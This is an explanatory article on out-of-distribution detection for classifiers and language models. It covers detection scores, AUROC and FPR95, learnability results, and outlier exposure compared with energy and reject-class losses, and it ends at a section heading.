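# Out-of-distribution detection with outlier exposure, ensembles, pseudo-labels and prefix tuning

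## The detection task, its scores and the data it may draw on

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the distribution that the model's training data represents. A classifier with ten classes normally assigns every input to one of the ten, often with high confidence, because it was not trained to give any other answer. An OOD detector passes familiar inputs to the model and holds back unfamiliar ones, so that the surrounding system can abstain, ask a person or collect more information.

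An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution behind the training data, and OOD if it comes from any other. An input can be OOD for very different reasons. Suppose a bank trains an assistant to sort customers' messages into a few dozen request types, such as lost cards, balances and transfers. If a customer asks it to book a restaurant table, the message fits none of the assistant's classes, which is a semantic shift. If another customer reports a lost card in heavy slang, when the training messages were all short and neutral, the class is known and only the style is new. This is a background shift, which many researchers call "covariate shift".

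Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, formalize the distinction. They split any representation of an input $x$ into semantic features $\phi_s(x)$, which vary with the class label, and background features $\phi_b(x)$, which do not. They assume the two parts are independent, so that $p(x) = p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x))$. A semantic shift mainly changes the distribution of $\phi_s$, and a background shift mainly that of $\phi_b$. Real shifts often change both, and they classify such a shift by the more prominent change.

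OOD inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the ID data. If mortgages are not among the assistant's request types, a question about remortgaging a house is near-OOD, since almost all its words also appear in ordinary banking messages. The restaurant booking is far-OOD. For images, *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) uses a classifier whose two classes are cat breeds, the Ragdoll and the Sphynx. A Scottish Fold is near-OOD for this classifier, and a dog is far-OOD. A pencil drawing of a Ragdoll would be a background shift. No agreed measure separates near from far, and researchers mostly rely on pairs of datasets. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, as a near-OOD pair. Its example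 of a far-OOD pair is CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

Large pretrained models complicate the definition because their training data covers so much. CLIP was trained on a vast collection of captioned images, very likely including both dogs and Scottish Folds. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an image as OOD for such models if it belongs to none of the classes the user lists, whatever the pretraining data contained. Similarly, a restaurant booking is OOD for the bank's assistant, even though its language model was trained on plenty of restaurant reviews, because OOD is defined relative to the banking messages.

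### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector computes one number per input, the OOD score $s(x)$. It accepts $x$ as ID if the score reaches a threshold, $s(x) \geq \lambda$, and rejects it otherwise. A higher score here always means "more ID", though *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) and some other papers use the opposite sign. Setting the threshold requires no OOD data. The builder scores held-out ID inputs and picks $\lambda$ so that the detector accepts 95% of them.

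Most scores start from a classifier's logits, the raw outputs $f_1, \dots, f_K$ for its $K$ classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_k = \exp(f_k)/\sum_c \exp(f_c)$. The Mahalanobis score instead uses a vector $z$ of features from an inner layer, the mean $\mu_k$ of those features for each class, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. Perplexity uses a language model instead of a classifier. The model assigns a probability to each of the $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text.

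| Score | Formula, signed so that higher means more ID | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $\max_k p_k$ | Probability of the predicted class |
| Maximum logit | $\max_k f_k$ | Support for the predicted class before normalisation |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | Concentration of the whole prediction |
| Energy | $T \log \sum_k \exp(f_k/T)$ | A smoothed maximum of the logits, with temperature $T$ |
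| Mahalanobis distance | $-\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$ | Closeness to the nearest class centre, relative to the spread of the data |
| Perplexity | $\exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$ | Average probability per token |

Two predictions can have the same maximum softmax probability but differ on other classifier scores. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give a maximum softmax probability of 0.976, and so do logits of 2, −2 and −3, because subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. However, the maximum logit falls from 5 to 2, and the energy score (at $T=1$) falls from 5.02 to 2.02. If OOD inputs tend to produce low logits for every class, the maximum logit and the energy score can therefore help detect them even when the softmax probabilities are unchanged. Entropy can also differ when the maximum probability is the same. Predictions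 of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have a maximum of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

Papers usually define energy with a minus sign, so the quantity in the table is the negative energy. Perplexity is usually the inverse of the formula above. A perplexity of 20 means that the language model was on average as unsure as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens, so a familiar text has a low perplexity. The formula averages over tokens because the probability of a whole text shrinks with every added word, and a detector based on that probability would mostly pick out long messages.

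### Measuring a detector

The most common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{ID}}) > s(x_{\text{OOD}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(x_{\text{ID}}) = s(x_{\text{OOD}})\big).$$

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100% and a random one 50%. Values below 50% do occur, and mean that the detector tends to score OOD inputs as more ID-like than actual ID inputs. AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a deployed system uses only one. FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs, and is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts. These count as false positives because ID is the positive class. Arora and colleagues report a similarly named measure, FAR95, which is the share of ID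 inputs wrongly flagged as OOD at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. FAR95 swaps the roles of ID and OOD, so it is not comparable with FPR95.

Take a hypothetical test set of 4,500 ID and 1,000 OOD messages and a detector with an FPR95 of 10%. The threshold accepts 4,275 of the ID messages and wrongly rejects 225. It also lets through 100 of the 1,000 OOD messages. Of the 4,375 messages that reach the assistant, then, 2.3% are OOD. Few banks will find that one message in five or six is out of scope, however, and the picture changes when OOD messages are rarer:

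| OOD messages beside 4,500 ID | OOD messages accepted | OOD share of accepted messages | OOD share of rejected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.3% | 80% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.23% | 29% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.02% | 3.8% |

The detector is the same in every row, with the same AUROC and FPR95. As OOD messages become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the messages that reach the assistant, mostly because they make up a smaller share of the traffic. Legitimate requests, meanwhile, make up a growing share of the rejected messages. In the last row, 225 of the 234 rejected messages are ordinary banking requests, so a bank that hands every rejected message to an employee would pay almost entirely for handling false alarms.

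AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, does depend on the mix. Recall is the share of the positive class that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. With OOD as the positive class (AUPR-OUT), the detector above has a recall of 90% at this threshold in all three rows, and the last column of the table gives its precision. AUPR-IN treats ID as positive. Lang and colleagues recommend AUPR when one class heavily outnumbers the other. Its drawback is that the baseline changes with the mix, because a random detector scores about the share of the positive class. For AUPR-OUT, that share is 18% in the first row and 0.2% in the last, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without the proportions of its test set.

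Which score works better seems to depend on the kind of shift. By Bayes' rule and the independence assumption above, $p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s(x) \mid y)\,p(y)$. The background features drop out, so a detector that relies on a classifier's confidence should miss background shift. A language model's perplexity, by contrast, depends on everything in the text. Arora and colleagues tested this in 2021 with two small models fine-tuned on the ID data, using the classifier RoBERTa for maximum softmax probability and GPT-2 for perplexity. When short film reviews were ID and Yelp business reviews were OOD, a background shift, perplexity reached an AUROC of 98.7% and maximum softmax probability 57.5%. Perplexity did better on 11 of 12 background pairs. For a semantic shift, with five news topics as ID and all remaining topics as OOD, maximum softmax probability did better, with 78.9% against 60.2%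 for perplexity. Only two pairs tested semantic shift, so there is less evidence for that half of the finding.

The low figure on Yelp may not be a failure, because the film-review classifier labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than on its own test data, and so had good reason to be confident. Whether a detector should have rejected those reviews depends on what the builder wants. A bank, for example, would usually prefer its assistant to handle the slangy report of a lost card. Lang and colleagues limit their survey mainly to semantic shift. Later work found the same pattern with a different kind of score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) introduced a detector that examines how smoothly a network transforms an input from layer to layer. It beat every competitor on background shift, where some of the others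 did worse than chance, but did poorly on semantic shift.

### Why some assumption about OOD inputs is unavoidable

Each of these scores does well on shifts that match its built-in bias. Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that, in general, neither a better algorithm nor more ID data removes the need for a bias.

In this set-up, the training sample contains only ID inputs, while the test inputs mix ID and OOD in a proportion that is unknown, with $\alpha$ denoting the OOD share. The set-up includes a collection of possible worlds, each with its own ID and OOD distributions. Detection is learnable over that collection if a single algorithm approaches the lowest error its family of classifiers permits as the ID data grows, at a rate that holds in every world. If the collection contains all possible worlds, no algorithm can do this unless the family is trivial, meaning that all its classifiers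 make the same ID-or-OOD decisions.

The reason is that the algorithm's error is linear in the OOD share $\alpha$, while the lowest achievable error may not be. A detector's error is $(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}} + \alpha R_{\text{out}}$, where $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are its error rates on ID and OOD inputs. Since the training sample carries no information about $\alpha$, the algorithm returns the same detector for every $\alpha$. Suppose OOD inputs look exactly like ID inputs and only two detectors are available, one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything. Their errors are $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, so the lower of the two rises to one half at $\alpha = 0.5$ and then falls. An algorithm that accepts everything is the best choice at $\alpha = 0.1$, but at $\alpha = 0.9$ it errs on 90% of inputs, while rejecting everything would err on 10%.

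Even partial overlap between ID and OOD inputs causes this problem if the family contains a classifier that makes no errors on ID inputs and one that makes none on OOD inputs. Such overlap is common in practice. If customers write "please cancel it" about both a card payment and a hotel booking, no rule based only on the text can classify both messages correctly.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can remain unlearnable even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap. This holds with no limit on the family of classifiers, and even if the amount of data needed is allowed to differ from one world to the next. Fang and colleagues had already shown a weaker form of this for limited families. However many messages the bank collects, there are others it has not seen. In one possible world the unseen messages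 are ordinary banking requests, in another some of them are OOD, and both worlds could have produced the same training set. Whether a detector accepts or rejects the unseen messages, it does badly in one of these worlds. No learning rule can keep its expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in all such worlds, a bound that equals a quarter when half the inputs are OOD.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, both with and without overlap. Because AUROC ignores the OOD share, the fact that this share is unknown cannot be the only source of the difficulty.

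Detection becomes learnable again under certain assumptions about the ID and OOD data. One way to define "far-OOD" is to suppose that every OOD input lies farther than some known distance $\tau$ from every ID input. A detector can then accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example. This region contains no OOD inputs, and it covers more of the ID data as training examples are added. Garov and Chaudhuri also found that detection is learnable for near-OOD inputs, where no such gap exists, if there is a known bound on how fast the density of either the ID or the OOD data can change. Other plausible assumptions are not enough. For example, knowing that the ID data fill a convex region, one without dents or holes, does not make detection learnable in two or more dimensions.

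However, the detector needs $\tau$, or the bound on the density, in advance, and the distance to the nearest OOD input cannot be determined from ID data alone. The theorems are also worst-case results, so they do not predict that a given detector will fail on given data. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have benign properties of this sort. If so, a good benchmark result is evidence about the kinds of OOD input in the benchmark, and applies to other kinds only as far as they share those properties. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reaches a compatible result. It derives the features that a detector should use from assumed ID and OOD distributions, and different assumptions yield different features.

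### The data a builder may have

Builders can introduce assumptions about OOD inputs through the form of the score or through data. How much they must assume without evidence depends on what they have besides the model.

At minimum, a builder has ID inputs without labels, such as a log of banking messages from before the assistant existed. These are enough to compute perplexity and a simple Mahalanobis distance with a single centre, but not to train a classifier. With ID labels, here the request type of each message, the builder can train a classifier and use all the scores in the table. Labels also shape the features the network learns. On CIFAR-100, Du and colleagues found that ID labels improved AUROC by 12.3% for near-OOD inputs and by 6.06% for far-OOD inputs. They explain that a network trained without labels tends to place two cat breeds, Ragdolls and Scottish Folds, close together,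 but places a dog elsewhere with or without labels.

Auxiliary outliers are OOD examples that the builder collects for training without knowing which OOD inputs the detector will later receive. For the bank, they might be sentences from an encyclopaedia or posts from a public forum. They are easy to collect but cover only part of what people can write, and Lang and colleagues warn that a small selection can bias the detector towards the OOD inputs in that selection.

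Wild data are the unlabelled messages that the deployed assistant receives. They follow a mixture $(1-\pi)P_{\text{in}} + \pi P_{\text{out}}$, where the OOD share $\pi$ is unknown. They include the OOD inputs that the detector needs to catch, mixed with legitimate requests. If OOD messages are rare, as in the last row of the earlier table, even a large log may contain only a few.

Targeted OOD data come from the same source as the OOD inputs that the detector will face, and are already labeled as OOD. They are the most helpful kind of data to have, and they make detection close to ordinary classification. As an upper bound for their experiments, Arora and colleagues trained a logistic regression on word counts with access to the OOD data. It reached an AUROC of at least 96.7% on every background shift. On the news topics it reached only 72.0%, below the 78.9% of maximum softmax probability,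 so targeted data do not make up for a model that is too simple to tell the topics apart.

Lang and colleagues also group methods for text by the data available, in three classes: OOD data available (in quantity or only a few examples), OOD data unavailable but ID labels available, and neither available. They place outlier exposure, which trains a model to be unconfident on auxiliary outliers, in the first class. The second includes deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, and methods that generate pseudo-outliers, which are artificial stand-ins for OOD data. It also includes prefix tuning, which learns a few vectors in front of a frozen language model, although they describe this method as unsupervised.

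The three classes are too coarse for these techniques. They do not separate auxiliary outliers from targeted OOD data, and they leave out wild data. One boundary between them is also unclear, because Lang and colleagues count sentences from other corpora as pseudo-outliers, under "OOD data unavailable", but outlier exposure trains on much the same material. The following table therefore uses the finer list. Every variant also needs ID inputs, and a dash means that the variant does not need that type of data.

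| Technique and variant | ID labels | Auxiliary outliers | Wild data | Targeted OOD data | Assumption about later OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure with collected outliers | usual | needed | – | – | They resemble the outliers enough for low confidence to carry over |
| Outlier exposure with pseudo-outliers | usual | – | – | – | They lie where the generator places its examples |
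| Classifier with an extra OOD class | needed | – | – | needed | They come from the source of the training examples |
| Deep ensemble | needed | – | – | – | Separately trained networks disagree about them |
| Ensemble of classifiers that each leave out part of the ID data | needed | – | – | – | They behave like the part left out |
| Pseudo-labels on deployment inputs | usual | – | needed | – | They match the OOD part of the wild data |
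| Pseudo-labels on an auxiliary corpus | needed | needed | – | a few | They resemble the few known examples |
| Pseudo-labels from clusters of ID inputs | – | – | – | – | They fall outside the clusters |
| Prefix tuning on ID inputs | – | – | – | – | The prefix raises their likelihood less than that of ID inputs |
| Prefix tuning with ID labels | needed | – | – | – | The same, with one prefix informed by the classes |
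| Prefix tuning with OOD examples | optional | – | – | needed | They come from the source of the examples |

"Usual" marks variants that normally train a classifier but can work without one. Lang and colleagues note, for instance, that without ID labels, outlier exposure becomes a ranking loss that pushes the scores of ID inputs and outliers apart by a margin.

Access to the model limits the choice of method as much as data do. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods for conventional models by whether the builder may train the model or must use it as it is. Outlier exposure and deep ensembles require training. Prefix tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the builder still has to compute gradients through them. A bank that rents its language model through an interface that returns only text can use none of these methods on that model. It also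 can't compute most of the scores above, because it sees neither logits nor token probabilities. It would have to run a separate detector on inputs before they reach the model.

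## Training a classifier with outlier exposure

Outlier exposure (OE) trains a classifier to make unconfident predictions on auxiliary outliers, in the hope that it will also be unconfident on later OOD inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced the method and tested it on images and text. If the bank from the previous section used encyclopaedia sentences as outliers, its assistant would learn to spread its probability evenly over the request types for those sentences. If this behaviour generalises to restaurant bookings, their maximum softmax probability also falls, and the detector rejects them.

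### One training step

The builder usually starts with a finished classifier and fine-tunes it. Each step takes a batch of labelled ID inputs and a batch of outliers, typically 128 and 256 in the image experiments. The ID batch gives the ordinary classification loss. The outlier batch gives a penalty, the cross-entropy $H$ between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the prediction. The training procedure minimises the sum, with a weight $\lambda$ on the penalty:

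$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U};p(x'))\big], \qquad H(\mathcal{U};p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k.$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes predicts (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for an outlier. The penalty is $-(\ln 0.90 + 2\ln 0.05)/3 \approx 2.03$, while the minimum, reached by a uniform prediction, is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The gradient on each logit is $p_k - 1/K$, here (0.57, −0.28, −0.28), so gradient descent lowers the logit of the predicted class and raises the other two. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a step of size 1 directly on the logits, the top probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85 and the penalty from 2.03 to 1.80. With $\lambda = 1$, the top probability falls to 0.79. In actual training, a step changes the network's weights rather than the logits directly, so it also shifts the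 predictions for other inputs. OE can therefore affect OOD inputs that the builder never collected, but it can also harm predictions on ID inputs.

The weight matters most where the network cannot distinguish ID inputs from outliers. Suppose a kind of input is equally common in both sets, and its ID examples all belong to the first class. The classification loss pushes $p_1$ towards 1 and the penalty pushes it towards 1/3. The two gradients cancel at $p_1 = (1+\lambda/3)/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.78 for $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.67 for $\lambda = 1$. A larger weight therefore lowers confidence more on ID inputs that resemble the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose these values using separate validation outliers, such as noise and scrambled ID images, and kept the effect on classification accuracy negligible.

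The general objective allows any original loss $\mathcal{L}$ and any matching outlier loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}$ for a model $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(f(x'),f(x),y)\big]\Big].$$

A density model assigns a likelihood to each input and has no class probabilities to flatten. For PixelCNN++, a density model for images, the outlier loss compares the negative log-likelihoods (nll) of an ID image and an outlier:

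$$\max\{0,\ \text{number of pixels} + \text{nll}(x_{\text{in}}) - \text{nll}(x_{\text{out}})\}.$$

The margin loss for image density models reaches zero once the outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeds that of the in-distribution image by at least one unit per pixel. For language models, the penalty is again the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, here over the possible tokens at each position of the outlier text. Text classifiers use the same loss as image classifiers, with sentences as outliers.

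### The original experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues tested five image classifiers and three text classifiers. The ID sets for the image classifiers were SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of objects) and Places365 (scenes). The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, for the first three sets and from ImageNet-22K, which covers about 22,000 classes, for the other two. The text classifiers sorted newsgroup posts by topic (20 Newsgroups), questions by type (TREC) and film reviews by sentiment (SST), with sentences from Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) as outliers. The researchers used eight or nine OOD test sets for each image classifier, including random noise, textures and other photo collections, and ten for each text classifier.

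The table gives averages over the test sets, with maximum softmax probability as the score. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the previous section's FAR95, the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. For text they use a threshold that catches 90%.

| ID set | AUROC before | AUROC with OE | ID inputs flagged before | ID inputs flagged with OE |
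|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 82.7% | 97.7% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC (text) | 82.1% | 99.3% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST (text) | 61.6% | 89.3% | 74.9% | 27.3% |

These average gains are large, but the gains on some near-OOD inputs were small. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, AUROC rose by about 22 points on the three artificial test sets (two kinds of noise and one of coloured blobs) and by about 13 points on textures, house numbers and scenes. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, it rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. The Places365 classifier's AUROC rose only from 61.5% to 63.1% on 69 scene categories missing from its training data. The near-OOD gain was larger with CIFAR-10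 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, where AUROC rose from 87.9% to 93.3%.

In the text experiments, the OOD sets for the film-review classifier included IMDB film reviews and Yelp reviews, which also express sentiment. OE raised AUROC from 54.3% to 85.9% on IMDB and from 54.2% to 92.7% on Yelp. These count as successes in the table, but both are background shifts, and a builder may not want to reject reviews that a film-review classifier can mostly label correctly. Arora and colleagues found this to be the case for Yelp.

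Training from scratch with outliers worked better than fine-tuning with them. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave a classification error of 5.16% and flagged 34.9% of ID inputs. Fine-tuning with OE gave an error of 5.27% and flagged 9.5%, while training with OE from the start gave an error of 4.26% and flagged 6.15%. Hendrycks and colleagues still fine-tuned in most experiments because it takes less time and sometimes less memory. Ten passes over the ID data were enough to fine-tune most image classifiers, and two were enough for text classifiers.

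A classifier trained with OE learns to flatten its whole prediction on outliers, but the maximum probability captures only part of that change. Using $H(\mathcal{U};p(x))$ as the score instead reduced the share of ID inputs that were flagged from 14.0% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet and from 38.5% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100.

OE also helped models that are not classifiers. PixelCNN++, trained on CIFAR-10, gave the house numbers in SVHN a higher likelihood than the photographs it had trained on, and its AUROC on SVHN was 15.8%. OE raised this to 75.8%. OE also raised average AUROC from 81.2% to 99.2% for a language model that predicts words, and from 77.5% to 86.3% for one that predicts characters.

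Researchers should no longer repeat the CIFAR and SVHN experiments with the original outliers, which came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Its creators withdrew the dataset in 2020, after other researchers found racist and sexist labels and pornographic pictures in it. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported that nearly 2,000 images were labelled with a racial slur, and that the creators apologised and asked others to delete their copies. The creators had collected the images automatically through searches for more than 53,000 nouns. Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled* reported that the pictures were so small that people could hardly check them by eye, and quoted the creators as saying that the set "will not be put back online". Later experiments therefore often use different outliers, and any difference between their results and the 2018 figures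 may reflect the change of data as well as the change of method.

### Other losses on the same data

OE's penalty depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it ignores the overall level of the logits, which the energy score captures. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, built a training loss on that score. With $s(x) = \log\sum_k \exp f_k(x)$, the negative energy at temperature 1, they add this to the classification loss:

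$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\,a - s(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}\big[\max(0,\,s(x') - b)^2\big]\Big).$$

On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used $a = 23$, $b = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. (They state the margins as energies, $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$.) The loss penalizes an ID input if it scores below 23 and an outlier if it scores above 5. An outlier with logits (2.89, 0, 0) scores 3.0 and gets no penalty, although its prediction is a confident (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), as in the earlier example. Adding 20 to every logit leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the score to 23.0 and the penalty to $18^2 = 324$ before weighting by $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between the ID and outlier scores, but then the scores did not settle during training.

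Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models with the energy loss and with OE, using the same schedule and outliers, and the energy loss did better on all three ID sets. Average FPR95, in the usual sense of the share of OOD inputs accepted, was 3.3% against 8.5% on CIFAR-10, 47.6% against 58.1% on CIFAR-100 and 2.5% against 4.0% on SVHN. They used only one random seed for each model. More than half of the gain on CIFAR-100 came from one test set, SVHN, where FPR95 fell from 65.9% to 29.0%. On each of the other five test sets it fell by between 4 and 7 points.

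A reject class is an extra output, number $K+1$, that serves as the correct label for every outlier. The detector can use one minus the probability of that class as its score. The previous section listed this design under targeted OOD data, but it also works with auxiliary outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found it less competitive than OE, even when they added exposure to outliers. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, reports that adding a class, which OE does not require, disrupts the features a fine-tuned network has already learned. The evaluation therefore restarted training from general pretrained weights.

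The builder can also train a discriminator, a classifier with a single output that distinguishes ID inputs from outliers. The discriminator needs no class labels. It can be an independent network or share every layer except the last with the ordinary classifier.

### What the losses estimate

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) considers what each method would output if it minimised its expected loss perfectly, and shows that these losses all estimate combinations of the same two quantities. The first, $r(x)$, is the probability that an input came from the ID data rather than from the training outliers. The second, $c(x)$, is the probability of the input's most likely class if it is ID.

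For OE, the expected loss at a given input is a cross-entropy whose target is the class distribution with probability $r$ and the uniform distribution with probability $1-r$. (This takes $\lambda$ as the ratio of outliers to ID inputs.) A cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so the ideal prediction for class $k$ is

$$p_k(x) = r(x)\,p(k \mid x, \text{ID}) + \frac{1 - r(x)}{K}.$$

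The balance of 0.67 in the earlier example is the case $r = 0.5$ and $K = 3$. For the energy loss, the ideal score is a weighted average of the two margins, $23r + 5(1-r)$. The resulting scores are:

| Method and score | Value at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Discriminator | $r$ |
| Reject class, one minus its probability | $r$ |
| Energy loss, negative energy (CIFAR-10 margins) | $5 + 18r$ |
| Reject class, largest probability among the $K$ known classes | $r\,c$ |
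| Outlier exposure, maximum softmax probability | $r\,(c - 1/K) + 1/K$ |

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a score ranks the inputs. The scores in the top three rows give the same ranking, so they are equivalent as detectors. The other two, $rc$ and OE, also depend on $c$, and OE gives it more weight. Suppose the bank's assistant has three request types. A message about a payment is almost certainly a banking request but fits two types, so $r = 0.9$ and $c = 0.6$. "I've lost my card" clearly fits one type, but the writer may mean a library card, so $r = 0.5$ and $c = 1$. The payment message ranks higher by $r$ (0.9 against 0.5) and by $rc$ (0.54 against 0.50), but lower by OE (0.57 against 0.67).

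OE can fail even when ID inputs and outliers look nothing alike. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies the issuing country of one-euro coins from photographs, with poker chips as outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the right prediction for that side is uniform. OE trains the classifier to give poker chips a uniform prediction too, so the score cannot separate them from that side of the coin. A discriminator can easily separate them, and so can a reject class with either score. A bank whose customers often write only "please help" would face the same difficulty.

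Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the methods using the same network, training schedule and outliers, except that they used the energy loss only to fine-tune an already trained classifier. The outliers came from OpenImages, a set of about nine million photographs. The table shows FPR95, averaged over seven test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, and separately for the near-OOD pair. Most rows are means of five runs.

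| Method and score | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier (one run) | 53.0% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 80.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 15.5% | 54.4% | 35.2% | 83.5% |
| Reject class, $rc$ | 16.0% | 55.4% | 35.5% | 83.4% |
| Shared discriminator and classifier, $rc$ | 16.3% | 57.1% | 33.1% | 83.3% |
| Reject class, $r$ | 19.2% | 73.0% | 31.1% | 93.9% |
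| Shared discriminator, $r$ | 20.5% | 77.2% | 32.2% | 95.1% |
| Energy loss (one run) | 18.6% | 65.6% | 35.9% | 92.8% |

All of these losses greatly reduce the average error, and the differences between them are small. Averaged over five combinations of ID set and outliers, FPR95 was 60.8% for ordinary classifiers and between 18.4% and 19.6% for OE, the reject class and the shared discriminator with their various scores.

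The remaining differences mostly depend on which score is used. Ranked by $r$, the reject class and the shared discriminator do worse on average than the methods that also use $c$ for CIFAR-10, but better for CIFAR-100. The energy loss does worse than those methods on average for both datasets. On the near-OOD pair, all three do much worse. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, a discriminator trained on its own to tell CIFAR-100 from OpenImages had an AUROC of 50.1%, no better than chance, while an ordinary classifier reached 76.1%. Learning to recognise the outliers did not help the discriminator detect near-OOD inputs, so the other methods seem to detect them through the classifier's own uncertainty.

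This also suggests that the energy loss may have won in 2020 partly because of which test sets went into the average. In theory the energy loss ranks by $r$, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the reject class ranked by $r$ was especially good at separating CIFAR-100 from house numbers, with an FPR95 of 11.9% against 45.3% for OE. House numbers also accounted for most of the gain that Liu and colleagues reported, and their six test sets for CIFAR-100 did not include CIFAR-10.

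A claim that one loss beats another is thus hard to interpret unless the comparison uses the same outliers, training schedule and score for both. The comparison should also report near-OOD results separately and cover several seeds. Tuning can matter more than the loss. For OE on CIFAR-100, average FPR95 was 52.4% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 35.0% at $\lambda = 1$. This gap is far wider than the gap between the CIFAR-100 averages of any two methods in the table that were trained with outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues stress that the equivalence holds only for ideal solutions, and real networks may approach these slowly or with different biases. For example, training a discriminator separately from the classifier gave a worse combined detector than training the two with shared layers (21.4% against 16.1% on CIFAR-10), although the ideal solutions are the same.

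The choice of loss does matter when most ID inputs lack labels, as at a bank with a long message log but few labelled requests. The discriminator can learn from the unlabelled inputs, whereas standard OE uses only the labelled ones. With labels for a tenth of CIFAR-10, OE had an average FPR95 of 86.4% and a classification accuracy of 72.5%, while the shared discriminator and classifier, with inputs ranked by $rc$, reached 29.7% and 86.7%. When the builder knows little about future inputs, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend $rc$, with either a reject class or a shared discriminator, as the safest option.

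Their analysis also explains why PixelCNN++ fails on house numbers. Ranking inputs by their true density under the ID data is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal discriminator between ID data and uniform noise. Such a discriminator does not need to learn how one kind of photograph differs from another.

### What the outliers must reveal about later inputs

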